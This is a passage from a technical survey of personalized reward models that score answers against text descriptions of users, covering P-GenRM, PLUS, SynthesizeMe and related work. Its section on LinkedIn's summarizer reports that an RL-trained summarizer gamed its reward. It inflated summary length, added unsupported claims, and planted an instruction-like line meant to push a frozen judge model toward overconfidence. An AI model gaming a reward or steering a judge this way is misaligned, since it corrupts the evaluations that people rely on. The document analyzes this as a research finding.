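Reward models that score answers by a text given at the time of use first used texts about answers, and only later texts about people. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, around system messages, which are standing instructions that a chatbot reads before the user's question. For each of about 66,000 questions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages with different values and an answer suited to each. To train a reward model, they picked one message and treated its answer as preferred and an answer written for another message as rejected. Both answers were serious attempts, so which one was better depended on the message.

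They then used the reward model to choose the best of 64 answers from their own 7-billion-parameter language model. The average rating rose from 4.14 to 4.28 out of 5, and from 4.24 to 4.31 for a version they had already trained on preferences. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the training data and gave these ratings, so the result shows agreement with GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of the messages more than with any user's preferences.

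In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers. They trained a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives scores, on 150 of the principles and tested it on the other 50. Ten language models wrote the test answers. Four others scored and ranked them, and Yu and colleagues kept the consensus ranking only if two people accepted it. Their 8-billion-parameter model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the same model before training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. When they turned off the written reasoning, accuracy fell to 73.9%, and when they removed the principles from both training and testing, it fell to 67.4%. That is still well above 50%, so some answers were better under most principles.

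A principle such as "use clear language without jargon" directly describes a good answer, and anyone can check whether an answer follows it. When a reward model is given a description of a user instead, it has to infer what that user would want, and only the user can confirm whether it inferred correctly. The model can therefore reasonably be almost certain of a score based on a principle, but usually not of one based on a description of a user.

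Pitis and colleagues tested the same trained model with three kinds of text. It was right 98.5% of the time with a sentence stating what mattered, 96.2% with an account of the situation behind the question, and 80.3% with one of five invented user profiles, each applied to the whole test set. The profile labels were GPT-4 Turbo's judgements of what each user would prefer, so errors in them could explain part of the drop.

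### Turning a description into a rubric

The rubric design turns a description of a user into criteria for scoring answers to one question. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model to do this. The model reads the question, the two answers, some of the user's past choices and, where available, the user's stated preferences. It first writes a persona and an analysis of what this user probably wants in the current situation. It then lists criteria with weights that add up to 100, scores each answer from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and takes the weighted average.

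For Ines, the model might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a concrete next step | 50 | 9 | 5 |
| Respects her father's independence | 30 | 6 | 9 |
| Gets to the point | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| **Weighted score** | | **8.1** | **5.6** |

Answer A gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.1, and Answer B gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.6. P-GenRM's training depends only on which answer scores higher, so the size of the 2.5-point gap has no fixed meaning. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap would be a log-odds, and 2.5 would mean a 92% chance that Ines prefers A.

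The rubric is meant to change with the question. Zhang and colleagues show two analyses that OpenAI's o3 model appears to have produced in the same format for one PRISM participant. For a request for music, the criteria include specific recommendations (with a weight of 30), factual accuracy (20) and creativity (10). For a question about moral responsibility, the rubric omits creativity and includes philosophical engagement (15). The weights may not follow from the analysis, even when the analysis is readable. According to the second analysis, the user rated values much more highly on ethical topics, but the rubric gives values and tone only 5, compared with 10 for values and openness in the music rubric. Openness had moved to the philosophical criterion, which may explain part of the drop.

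### How P-GenRM learns to write rubrics

Zhang and colleagues train the model in three stages, starting from Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. In the first stage, o3 writes personas, rubrics and scores with access to both the user's past choices and their stated preferences. Zhang and colleagues then filter these examples and train the smaller model to imitate them.

The second stage removes the stated preferences from the input, so the model has to infer them from a few past choices. It uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several evaluations of the same pair, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

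R = 0.5 × process reward + 1.0 × outcome reward.

The outcome reward is 1 if the answer the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. For the process reward, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences. The total is the outcome reward plus half this rating, minus 0.1 if the output is in the wrong format. Ranking the answers correctly therefore counts for more than covering the preferences. If Ines chose A, an evaluation that ranks A first but covers only 40% of her stated preferences gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, while one that covers 90% but ranks B first gets 0.45.

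For users who stated no preferences, a language model infers a list from their history, so the process reward only measures agreement between two models' guesses. The process reward also doesn't test whether the weights and scores follow from the analysis.

The third stage gradually raises the share of hard negatives, pairs in which the rejected answer is difficult to tell from the chosen one. In this stage, Zhang and colleagues drop the process reward to let the model explore more freely.

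They tested each stage on PersonalRewardBench, a 2025 collection of real choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants. Despite its name, it's unrelated to the generated pairs of Ma and colleagues. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent.

| Training | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Imitation of o3 | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| Imitation, then process reward only | 69.1 | 60.9 |
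| Imitation, then outcome reward only | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| Imitation, then both rewards | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| All of this, then hard negatives | 72.7 | 65.3 |

Imitation brought the largest gain on Chatbot Arena, and reinforcement learning brought the largest on PRISM. Adding the process reward to the outcome reward raised accuracy by only about 1 point on each dataset. The standard errors are 1.4 to 2.2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 to 0.9 on PRISM, so the evidence for the process reward is weaker than for reinforcement learning as a whole. Accuracy was about half a point lower when both rewards had equal weight than with the chosen weights of 0.5 and 1.0, a difference too small to interpret.

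Training a reward model to imitate examples doesn't always improve its accuracy. When Yu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same data, accuracy fell to 62.3%, lower than the untrained model's. They attribute this to memorization. Their training data contained only scores and rankings, whereas o3's examples included full reasoning, which may be easier to apply to new cases.

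Zhang and colleagues also used P-GenRM as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Three language models rated how well its answers suited each user, and the average rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 3.16 without this training.

### Averaging over rubrics and similar users

Any one rubric may be a bad guess about the user, so P-GenRM can write several for the same question and average the scores. Suppose its second rubric for Ines puts more weight on her father's independence and gives A 7.2 and B 6.95, while a third also rewards thoroughness and gives A 6.0 and B 7.6. Averaged with the first rubric's scores, these come to 7.1 for A and 6.7 for B. A still scores higher, but by much less than under the first rubric. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences between rubrics, but it can't correct a misreading of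 the user that they all share.

The model can also use the preferences of similar users. To find them, Zhang and colleagues convert its written preference analyses into embeddings and sort these into 50 clusters. They then adjust the centre of each cluster so that, combined with the question and a user's past choices, it gives the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. This part of P-GenRM works like the embedding design, with the score as a product of two lists of numbers. For a new user, the system finds the nearest cluster, picks the most similar users, and scores the answers by their preferences too. The final score is

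average over the user's own rubrics + average over the similar users' rubrics.

| Own rubrics | Similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9 | 57.7 |

Adding eight similar users raised accuracy about as much as adding 16 extra rubrics for the user herself, with half as many additional evaluations. With 16 similar users, the whole gain disappeared. The formula gives similar users the same total weight whether there are eight or 16, so the gain probably disappeared because the additional eight resemble the user less. The last row supports this explanation, since other people's preferences alone were a poor substitute for the user's own. The whole Chatbot Arena test took about 14 minutes with one rubric and 23 minutes with 16 rubrics and eight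 similar users.

Borrowing from others could harm people with unusual tastes. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by cluster of PRISM participants for the version without this step. The clusters contained between 18 and 930 examples, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%. The average across clusters was 65.2%, close to the overall 65.3%, so small clusters didn't do much worse on average than large ones. But the clusters come from the model's analyses of its users, so a minority whose tastes it fails to recognize wouldn't appear as a separate cluster.

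### Adaptive personas and short histories

Zhang and colleagues tested whether writing a new persona for each question helps by comparing their adaptive method with SynthesizeMe, which writes one fixed persona per user. They used models with no additional training. With o3, accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 64.5% with the standard prompt, 67.7% with the fixed persona and 69.1% with the adaptive one. On PRISM, the figures were 56.3%, 58.5% and 63.9%. The order was the same with the smaller Qwen3-8B, with the adaptive persona ahead by 1.7 points on both datasets.

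The adaptive method differs from the fixed persona in more than one way. It also requires a weighted rubric, and its published prompt has space for the user's stated wishes and attribute ratings, which PRISM contains and Chatbot Arena doesn't. If Zhang and colleagues included this information, it could explain why the adaptive method improved o3's score by 5.4 points over the fixed persona on PRISM but only 1.4 on Chatbot Arena.

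P-GenRM needs only a few past choices. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy rose from 59.8% with one past choice to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, then levelled off at 72.5% with four. Zhang and colleagues therefore used three. They also gave the model three items of history when they tested it on LaMP-QA, which was not in its training data.

LaMP-QA doesn't record which answers people chose, so Zhang and colleagues built a substitute. Six language models answered each question, and three models scored the answers by the asker's criteria. The researchers added up the scores to rank the six answer-writing models in each of three subject areas. P-GenRM, with eight rubrics and four similar users, then scored the same answers without seeing the criteria. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. P-GenRM averaged 0.638, compared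 with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B, 0.581 for an 8-billion-parameter model with SynthesizeMe and 0.524 for plain Llama 3.1 8B.

These differences are the smallest possible for a ranking of six items. The correlation is 1 − Σd²/35, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and the smallest step between possible values is 2/35, or 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3-235B in two subject areas and one step behind in the third. With six items, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these did.

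The test is also weak evidence of personalization. It ranks answer-writing models by their total scores over many users, so a reward model could do well by recognizing which models write better answers in general. Two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote some of the answers. The PersonalRewardBench results, which use real people's choices, are much stronger evidence for P-GenRM.

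### Inferring traits from writing samples

A generative reward model can also work from a text that the user wrote for another purpose. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reads a sample of someone's writing, reasons about traits such as tone and phrasing, and scores how well each of two answers matches them. The model produces a description as part of its reasoning, so nobody has to write one beforehand.

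The preferred text in each training pair is either another text by the sample's author or the sample itself with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text is either by another author or generated by a language model, as a loosely related text or an imitation of the sample's author. The imitations are the hardest to reject because they share the author's obvious habits. A larger model wrote the reasoning for each pair, and the researchers discarded any reasoning that favoured the wrong text. They trained the reward model to imitate the remaining examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right order, 0 for the wrong order and −1 for an invalid format.

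The 7-billion-parameter PersRM-R1 model was 93.8% accurate on news articles and 94.6% accurate on emails and essays, all by authors who were absent from training. Before training, its accuracy was 77.6% and 75.8%. It was 92.3% accurate on kinds of writing that the training data didn't include, such as blogs and chat logs. On that test, imitation alone gave 82.2% and reinforcement learning alone gave 80.2%, so the two stages worked much better together. Llama 3.1 70B, with no special training, did about as well as PersRM-R1. Giving PersRM-R1 three writing samples instead of one added at most half a percentage point.

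The main test covers only five authors. If its pairs include the synonym versions, some are easy because one text is nearly a copy of the sample. The labels record who wrote a text, or which text resembles the author's writing, rather than which answer anyone preferred. Such labels suit a tool that drafts emails in the user's voice, but Ines might write long, warm emails herself and still want four plain sentences from an assistant.

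## Writing the description from a user's past behaviour

Few chatbot users write a description of themselves, and those who do can include only the preferences they have noticed. But most leave a history of prompts, conversations and sometimes choices between answers, and a language model can write a description from that. Suppose Ines has compared answers three times, on cleaning laboratory glassware, on exercises after a stroke and on music for her choir. Each time she picked the shorter answer, which opened with a recommendation. The description "Prefers short answers that start with advice" would help a reward model with the question about her father's driving. "Interested in chemistry, stroke care and singing" is also true, but wouldn't help it rank Answer A above Answer B.

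Researchers infer descriptions from a user's past behaviour by prompting a language model, by prompting one and then checking its description against more of the user's choices, or by training one to write the descriptions.

### Prompting a language model

When a model is only prompted to write the description, and not trained to, the result depends on the instructions. For PRISM, Nam and colleagues show the model a few of a user's past questions with the chosen and rejected answers, and ask for a summary of under 100 words that could guide future replies. They mention that people differ in how much detail, variety and fluency they like, and tell the model to ignore the topics of the conversations.

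*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested a version modelled on ChatGPT's memory feature. After each interaction, a language model adds one to five insights about the user to a running list. Giving this list to a language model predicting users' choices raised its accuracy in three of six tests and lowered it in the other three, mostly by less than the margin of error.

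Describing a user's preferences from their past choices is difficult partly because the choices come without reasons. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". This person may want a vegetarian option, an enthusiastic answer or a short one.

### Plausible personas for either answer

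Balepur and colleagues asked nine language models to infer personas from single choices between two answers. For each pair, the model described one person who would prefer the chosen answer and another who would prefer the rejected one. The personas had to describe broad traits without repeating the answers' wording. The pairs came from four datasets, covering general advice, Reddit questions, conversations with an assistant, and memory aids for learning vocabulary.

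In one pair, the question was where to find legal advice about injury prevention, and the rejected answer only pointed to one website. The persona inferred for that answer was a "direct and to-the-point" user who prefers concise, specific sources.

GPT-4o checked each persona by picking which of the two answers that person would prefer. It picked the intended answer for 91% of the personas written by Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model in the study, and this rate differed by only 6 points between personas for chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o's choices matched those of three doctoral students 90% of the time. The students also rated 80 personas and found both kinds plausible, but thought that those for rejected answers would apply to somewhat fewer people.

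The 91% measures whether a persona would explain a choice, not whether it describes the person who made it. A model that can explain the rejected answer almost as well as the chosen one could have written a convincing persona whichever answer Ines had picked, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence about her.

Such personas can still be useful as training data, because they turn a pair of answers into an example of what a certain kind of person might like. Balepur and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write answers for a given persona. They used only the chosen answers and their personas, since the rejected answers were of lower average quality. They compared this model with one trained on the same choices without personas, and gave both a persona at test time. A third model judged the answers on quality and fit to the persona, and these judgments were combined into a score from −100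 to 100, where 0 is a tie and positive scores favor the persona-trained model. That model scored 13.4 with personas inferred from chosen answers and 23.7 with personas inferred from rejected answers. Training without personas had apparently taught the other model to serve common tastes better than unusual ones.

The training also helped with personas written by real people. Eight students wrote 144 personas and rated the answers. They rated the persona-trained model's answers as significantly better tailored on the general advice questions, but the improvement was small on the assistant conversations. The trained model writes answers, so this experiment doesn't measure how well inferred personas work in a reward model.

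### Checking explanations against other choices

SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, uses a user's other choices to decide which explanations to keep. It sorts the user's conversations by date, then uses the earliest 50% to generate explanations, the next 20% to check them and the last 30% for the final test.

SynthesizeMe starts with a language model that has no information about the user. The model reads a prompt and two answers, reasons about which answer the user might prefer, and predicts a choice. SynthesizeMe discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's early choices, puts each set of remaining explanations in the model's prompt, and keeps the set that best predicts the choices reserved for checking.

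The language model then writes a persona from the surviving explanations and the choices they explain. Ryan and colleagues used an automatic optimizer to improve the instructions for this step by rewriting them and adding examples of personas that had predicted other users' choices well. They ran the optimizer only on PRISM, but the resulting instructions also worked on Chatbot Arena.

Finally, SynthesizeMe adds some of the user's past choices as examples. It repeats the first procedure with the persona in the prompt, again making ten attempts, and keeps the examples that give the best predictions on the checking set. The finished description consists of the persona and these examples. No model needs retraining, and one model can use a description written by another.

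The explanation "she likes chemistry" might correctly predict Ines's choice about glassware but would not predict her choice about choir music, while "she likes short answers" would predict both. With enough choices to check, the method should therefore separate a user's lasting preferences from patterns that only reflect the topic of a particular question.

Users have often made too few choices to check an explanation of their preferences reliably. The median Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' data made seven choices, which leaves one or two for checking. If ten sets of explanations each predicted two choices by independent coin flips, there would be a 94% chance that at least one set got both right. The median PRISM participant has 22 pairs, which leaves about four for checking, and the chance that at least one of ten random sets gets all four right is 48%. The real attempts aren't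 independent, but the calculation shows how easily a wrong explanation can pass such a small test.

The persona also contributes less than the method's name suggests. With Llama 3.3 70B on Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 62.0% with past choices alone and did not change when the persona was added. The persona alone did no better than no information about the user. The 8-billion-parameter model benefited from personas, especially with instructions optimized using the larger model. Ryan and colleagues think past choices convey nuances that personas miss.

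### Training the writer together with the reward model

Nobody knows the correct description of Ines, so a language model can't learn to write good descriptions by imitating correct ones. Nam and colleagues' method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), therefore defines a good description as one that helps the reward model predict what the user chooses next.

PLUS has two trainable parts. The summarizer, with weights θ, reads a user's history c and writes a description z. The reward model, with weights φ, reads z with a new prompt and scores two answers. Both parts share one loss:

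L(φ, θ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, preferred | z) − r_φ(x, rejected | z))], where z ~ π_θ(· | c).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the addition of π_θ(· | c), the summarizer's probability distribution over possible descriptions. E is the average over users, choices and descriptions drawn from that distribution. The loss can fall because the reward model makes better use of descriptions or because the summarizer writes more useful ones.

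Training alternates between the two parts:

1. The summarizer writes descriptions for a batch of users, and the reward model uses each one to predict a choice.
2. With the reward model fixed, the summarizer's weights change to make useful descriptions more likely.
3. With the summarizer fixed, the reward model trains on those descriptions in the ordinary way.
4. The cycle starts again with a new batch and new descriptions.

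Updating the summarizer is harder than updating the reward model, because a description is a sequence of sampled words and its usefulness is unknown until it is complete. PLUS therefore uses reinforcement learning. Every word earns a reward of 0 except the last, which earns

R = log σ(r_φ(x, preferred | z) − r_φ(x, rejected | z)).

Suppose Ines preferred the shorter of two new answers. If the description "prefers short answers" puts that answer 2 points ahead, the reward is −0.13. If "interested in chemistry" leaves the scores equal, the reward is −0.69. If a description put the longer answer 2 points ahead, the reward would be −2.13. The reward is never positive, so training pushes it toward zero.

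The summarizer is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Another network, the critic, estimates the expected reward at each point in the text, and training makes words more likely when they lead to a higher reward than the critic estimated. PPO limits how much one update can change a word's probability, and a separate penalty keeps the summarizer close to the original language model.

### A reward that changes during training

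The same description can receive different rewards at different times, because the reward model that scores it is also learning. Early in training, the words "prefers short answers" may not affect the reward model's scores. It scores both answers equally, and the summarizer's reward is −0.69. Once the reward model has learned what such words imply, it might score the short answer 1.5 points higher, which raises the reward to −0.20 even though the description hasn't changed. Nam and colleagues compare this to training several agents that must adapt to one another. They chose PPO because it works well in such cases, but warn that training may be sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rates. Their suggested remedies include first training the reward model on an untrained summarizer's texts, or freezing the summarizer after one pass through the data.

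Other methods avoid the problem by keeping the scorer fixed. *DUET* (2026) writes profiles for recommender systems and judges them by their usefulness in a fixed recommendation environment. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) uses a frozen language model to score them. In *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026), a profile receives one reward for helping to predict in words the user's next item and another, from a frozen embedding model, for producing a useful vector.

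A fixed reward model helps only if it can already use descriptions. When Nam and colleagues trained the summarizer with a fixed reward model, accuracy on their two main tests was between 42% and 54%, about what guessing would give. Training the summarizer and reward model together improves their performance but could lead to wording that only that reward model can use. *POPI* (2025), which also trains a summarizer by reinforcement learning, recommends constraining joint training so that other models can still use the summaries.

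### Cats, dogs and unfamiliar pets

The simplest test of PLUS has two kinds of artificial user, one that always prefers statements about cats and one that always prefers dogs. The summarizer sees three of a user's past choices. After training, it described one user as "interested in information about cat behavior and properties" and not in dogs. With this description, the reward model can rank almost any pair of statements in the dataset. An untrained summarizer instead wrote that a user "prefers short, factual information and tends to reject detailed anecdotes". The rejected statements may well have been longer, but this description leaves out which animal the user prefers.

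Nam and colleagues then tested the models on users who preferred birds or rabbits, animals that didn't appear in the training data. They also used two versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model on several qualities. In the two-attribute version, each artificial user values either helpfulness or honesty. In the four-attribute version, users value different combinations of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The researchers removed pairs of answers on which all users agreed.

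The table gives accuracy in percent for a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. The distributional model, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates how much scores vary across people but receives no information about the user. The vector method, variational preference learning, computes 512 numbers from a user's past choices.

| Information about the user | Cats and dogs | New pets | Two attributes | Four attributes |
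|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 44.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.5 |
| None (distributional model) | 46.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Learned user vector | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| Past choices as text | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Untrained summarizer | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| PLUS | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| True description | 100 | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

With cats and dogs, nearly every method that had information about the user succeeded. With new pets, the vector method fell to chance, probably because its numbers represented only "cat person" and "dog person". A description can name a rabbit even if the summarizer never saw one in training. Even the untrained summarizer reached 85.8%, so most of the advantage over vectors came from using words. The margin of error is about 10 points for both summarizers, so any added benefit from training is uncertain.

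On the two-attribute test, PLUS did as well as the true description, a sentence stating which attribute the user values. It recovered essentially all the information this reward model could use, though about 30% of its predictions were still wrong. On the four-attribute test, PLUS improved on the pooled model by 8.6 points, about half the 17-point improvement from the true description. With two larger reward models, PLUS achieved about 37% of the possible improvement.

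One reason may be that the history contains only two to four choices. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information, so two choices can distinguish at most four kinds of user. Distinguishing all 15 possible combinations of four attributes would take at least four choices.

PLUS doesn't need the rejected answers in the history. With only the chosen answers, presented as ordinary past conversations, it reached 68.3% and 62.5% on the two UltraFeedback tests, about the same as when the history included the rejected answers too. This matters because chatbot users usually see one answer at a time. Telling the summarizer which attributes users might care about gave 70.3% and 62.7%.

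### A stronger model as the summarizer

GPT-4o wrote less useful descriptions than the 3-billion-parameter summarizer in PLUS, even though it is a far more capable model. When Nam and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on GPT-4o's descriptions, accuracy was 59.3% on the two-attribute test and 60.8% on the four-attribute test. When they trained the summarizer together with a reward model of the same size, accuracy was 69.9% and 62.5%.

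The 10-point difference on the first test shows how much the summarizer can learn from the reward model's errors. In a dataset where users differ only in whether they value helpfulness or honesty, it can learn to look for signs of those two preferences and ignore everything else. GPT-4o had to guess which of a user's many possible traits would matter. But the advantage was under 2 points on the four-attribute test. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o a list of the attributes that can differ, although nobody has a complete list for real people.

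### Results with PRISM participants

To test on real people, Nam and colleagues trained the models on data from 1,000 PRISM participants, with three past examples in each history. They first tested the models on new conversations by the same people, then on 308 participants left out of training. The last row of the table is for a reward model that reads participants' own importance ratings from the survey.

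| Information about the user | Known users (%) | Unseen users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| None (distributional model) | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Learned user vector | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Past choices as text | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summarizer | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Participant's own ratings | 62.6 | 62.3 |

PLUS had the highest accuracy for known users, 3.1 points above the pooled model and 1.1 points above the distributional model, neither of which has information about individuals. The test set contains about 1,000 choices, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and either lead could be due to chance.

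For unseen users, PLUS did worse than both models that ignored the user, and 2.6 points worse than the same system with an untrained summarizer. Training may have fitted the descriptions and the reward model too closely to the 1,000 people in the data. Nam and colleagues attribute the poor results to the dataset being too small for how varied its participants were. The pooled and distributional models could predict what most people prefer, and this worked better for new participants than any of the personalized models.

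The problem also occurs when no summarizer infers the description. A reward model conditioned on the participants' own ratings didn't beat the pooled model on unseen users either. Those ratings differ little between participants on qualities such as helpfulness.

### PLUS summaries in larger models

The summaries were more useful to GPT-4o than to the small reward model. With a PLUS summary, GPT-4o predicted unseen users' choices with 72.1% accuracy, up from 65.9% without one. On controversial topics with known users, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 73.0%. Evidently, models other than that reward model can use the summaries. But GPT-4.1, which was more accurate to begin with, scored 74.4% on unseen users with or without them. Some of GPT-4o's improvement may therefore come from general guidance that GPT-4.1 didn't need, such as that people like detailed and balanced answers. Giving GPT-4o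 another user's summary would test this.

Nam and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer unseen participants' prompts with and without a summary, and report that the version with the summary won 72% of comparisons. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 69%. A reward model conditioned on participants' own survey ratings judged the answers, and no participant read them. The same kind of model predicted unseen users' real choices with 62.3% accuracy, slightly below the pooled model. The summaries changed the answers in a direction that this judge favoured, but the win rates don't measure how often people would prefer the answers written with a summary.

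The judge might also reward answers for mentioning the qualities in the survey. One personalized answer about cutting welfare benefits mentions how much the user values safety, one of the rated attributes. Another tells a user that the independence of cats may appeal to them because they value independence. A real reader could find such remarks odd.

### Descriptions of topics, or of everyone

PLUS is prompted to ignore topics, but it still described one PRISM participant as wanting detail and credible sources on "charity organization comparisons and architectural advice". The participant's next question was about abortion policy. The preference for detail might carry over, but the topics are irrelevant to the new question and could make the reward model apply the preference too narrowly.

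Ma and colleagues found that ordinary reward models became less accurate when given a profile of the user's past interests. They argue that these interests don't directly reveal what the user needs from the present answer. To help the reward model use profiles, they propose either fine-tuning it on them or training another model to infer likely criteria from the profile and question.

Removing the topics can leave a description that fits almost anyone. PLUS described another participant as leaning towards "a balanced response between detail and brevity", which doesn't favour a longer or shorter answer. Ryan and colleagues estimated how common this is by asking GPT-4o mini whether a SynthesizeMe persona strongly matched what a PRISM participant had said they wanted. For personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, the answer was yes for 56.1% of correct pairings, but also for about 47% of random ones.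 The difference was statistically significant for this model but not for the two smaller ones. When they grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the largest groups were about analytical depth, structured information, curiosity and accuracy, all of which plenty of people value.

### Too little history

Longer histories make inferred descriptions more useful. On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice between two and 15. Five choices were enough to beat the same model without personalization, but more than 10,000 of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users had made fewer than that, and Ryan and colleagues had to exclude them. When they added SynthesizeMe's descriptions to the training data for a reward model, only 18% of the Chatbot Arena examples came from users with enough data for a description, compared with 59% on PRISM.

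A history with many choices may still reveal little about a user. A PRISM participant may contribute several comparisons from one conversation, all reflecting the same subject and mood. Inferring preferences that depend on the situation takes still more data. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, a user wants short answers about news and long ones about food. A description based on one choice about either subject would lead to mistakes on the other. *POPI* does not settle how to tell when a history is too sparse or mixed to support an inference.

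### Summaries that exploit their reward

A summarizer rewarded for the accuracy of another model's predictions can learn to influence that model without describing the user better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, observed this at LinkedIn. Their summarizer condenses a member's profile, job applications and searches, about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) on average, into a short text. A larger, frozen model reads only this text and a job advertisement, then predicts whether the member applied. The summarizer's reward depends on whether the prediction is right.

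Without a length limit, the summaries rapidly grew longer, because a longer summary is more likely to include something that helps the prediction. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth but didn't stop it. Arora and colleagues then subtracted 0.00001 × (n − 150)² from the reward when a summary's length, n, exceeded 150 tokens. This penalty is 0.1 at 250 tokens and 0.9 at 450 tokens, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for a correct prediction. Length settled at around 150 tokens.

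A reward based on the frozen model's confidence caused a different problem. Let D be the log-odds the frozen model gives that the member applied. The reward was D if the member had applied and −D if not, limited to between −4 and 6. One summary from a model trained this way ended with an instruction to the model reading it, worded as a fact about the member: "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high".

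The formula encourages such exaggeration. If a member has a 60% chance of applying, the average reward before the limits is 0.6D − 0.4D = 0.2D, which grows with the model's confidence. The limits make this worse because they let a confident yes gain more when it is right than it loses when it is wrong. PLUS instead uses log σ of the score gap, whose average is highest when the predicted probability matches the true 60%, so a summary that made the reward model overconfident would lower the reward. PLUS can still reward descriptions that raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the user's tastes.

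Arora and colleagues had better results with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A language model that checked the summaries against the members' data gave them 89.5% for factual accuracy, compared with 84.7% under the confidence-based reward. They scored 94% for conciseness, up from 75%. Some summaries still ended with a list of jobs the member might like, which helped the frozen model but wasn't always supported by the data. These lists always appeared in a new paragraph, so the researchers subtracted 1 from the reward for any summary with more than one paragraph.

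Arora and colleagues put the summaries into LinkedIn's own model for predicting engagement with job advertisements, and measured how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one. Summaries from a prompted model scored 74.3%, the same as LinkedIn's hand-made features, while summaries from a model trained with these corrections scored 76.9%. Up to 750 tokens of the members' original text scored 74.7%. Twenty LinkedIn employees rated the factual accuracy of their own summaries 4.05 out of 5 on average. These results concern job searches, where a summary of topics is often what prediction requires, so they don't show that the same training would capture how someone likes questions answered.

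A summarizer is more likely to make unsupported claims when a user's history is sparse. The LinkedIn summarizer inferred skills in leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office from a profile that contained only a head teacher's current role and education. Arora and colleagues regard this as a useful way to fill gaps, and such guesses may well improve predictions on average. But the summary presents them in the same way as recorded facts. If a summarizer learned that most teachers like thorough explanations, it could attribute this preference to Ines before she had made any choices.

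## Training on the preferences of invented people

A reward model conditioned on descriptions has to learn what a phrase such as "keep it brief" implies about someone's choices, and real datasets contain few people to learn it from. If 1% of the people who rated answers in PRISM ask for brevity, the model has 14 such people and about 300 of their pairs, many with two answers of similar length. It needs more people, because more choices from the same 14 would do little to distinguish a wish for brevity from other traits they happen to share. Nam and colleagues blamed PRISM's size when their summaries failed on unseen users. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, likewise consider PRISM good for testing personalized models but think it has too little data for training them.

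Researchers therefore invent people by writing synthetic personas and having a language model choose between answers as each persona would. A persona usually has an age, a job, habits and opinions, while the simulated UltraFeedback users differ only in which of a few qualities they value. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) point out in *PERSONA* that researchers can't test a new model on PRISM's participants under the original conditions, whereas a simulated person can judge any number of new answers.

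### How researchers build such a dataset

Ines could be a synthetic persona. A developer might draw her age, sex and country from census records and have a language model add her chemistry teaching, her choir and her views on independence. The developer then picks questions for her, such as the one about her father's driving, and needs at least two answers to each.

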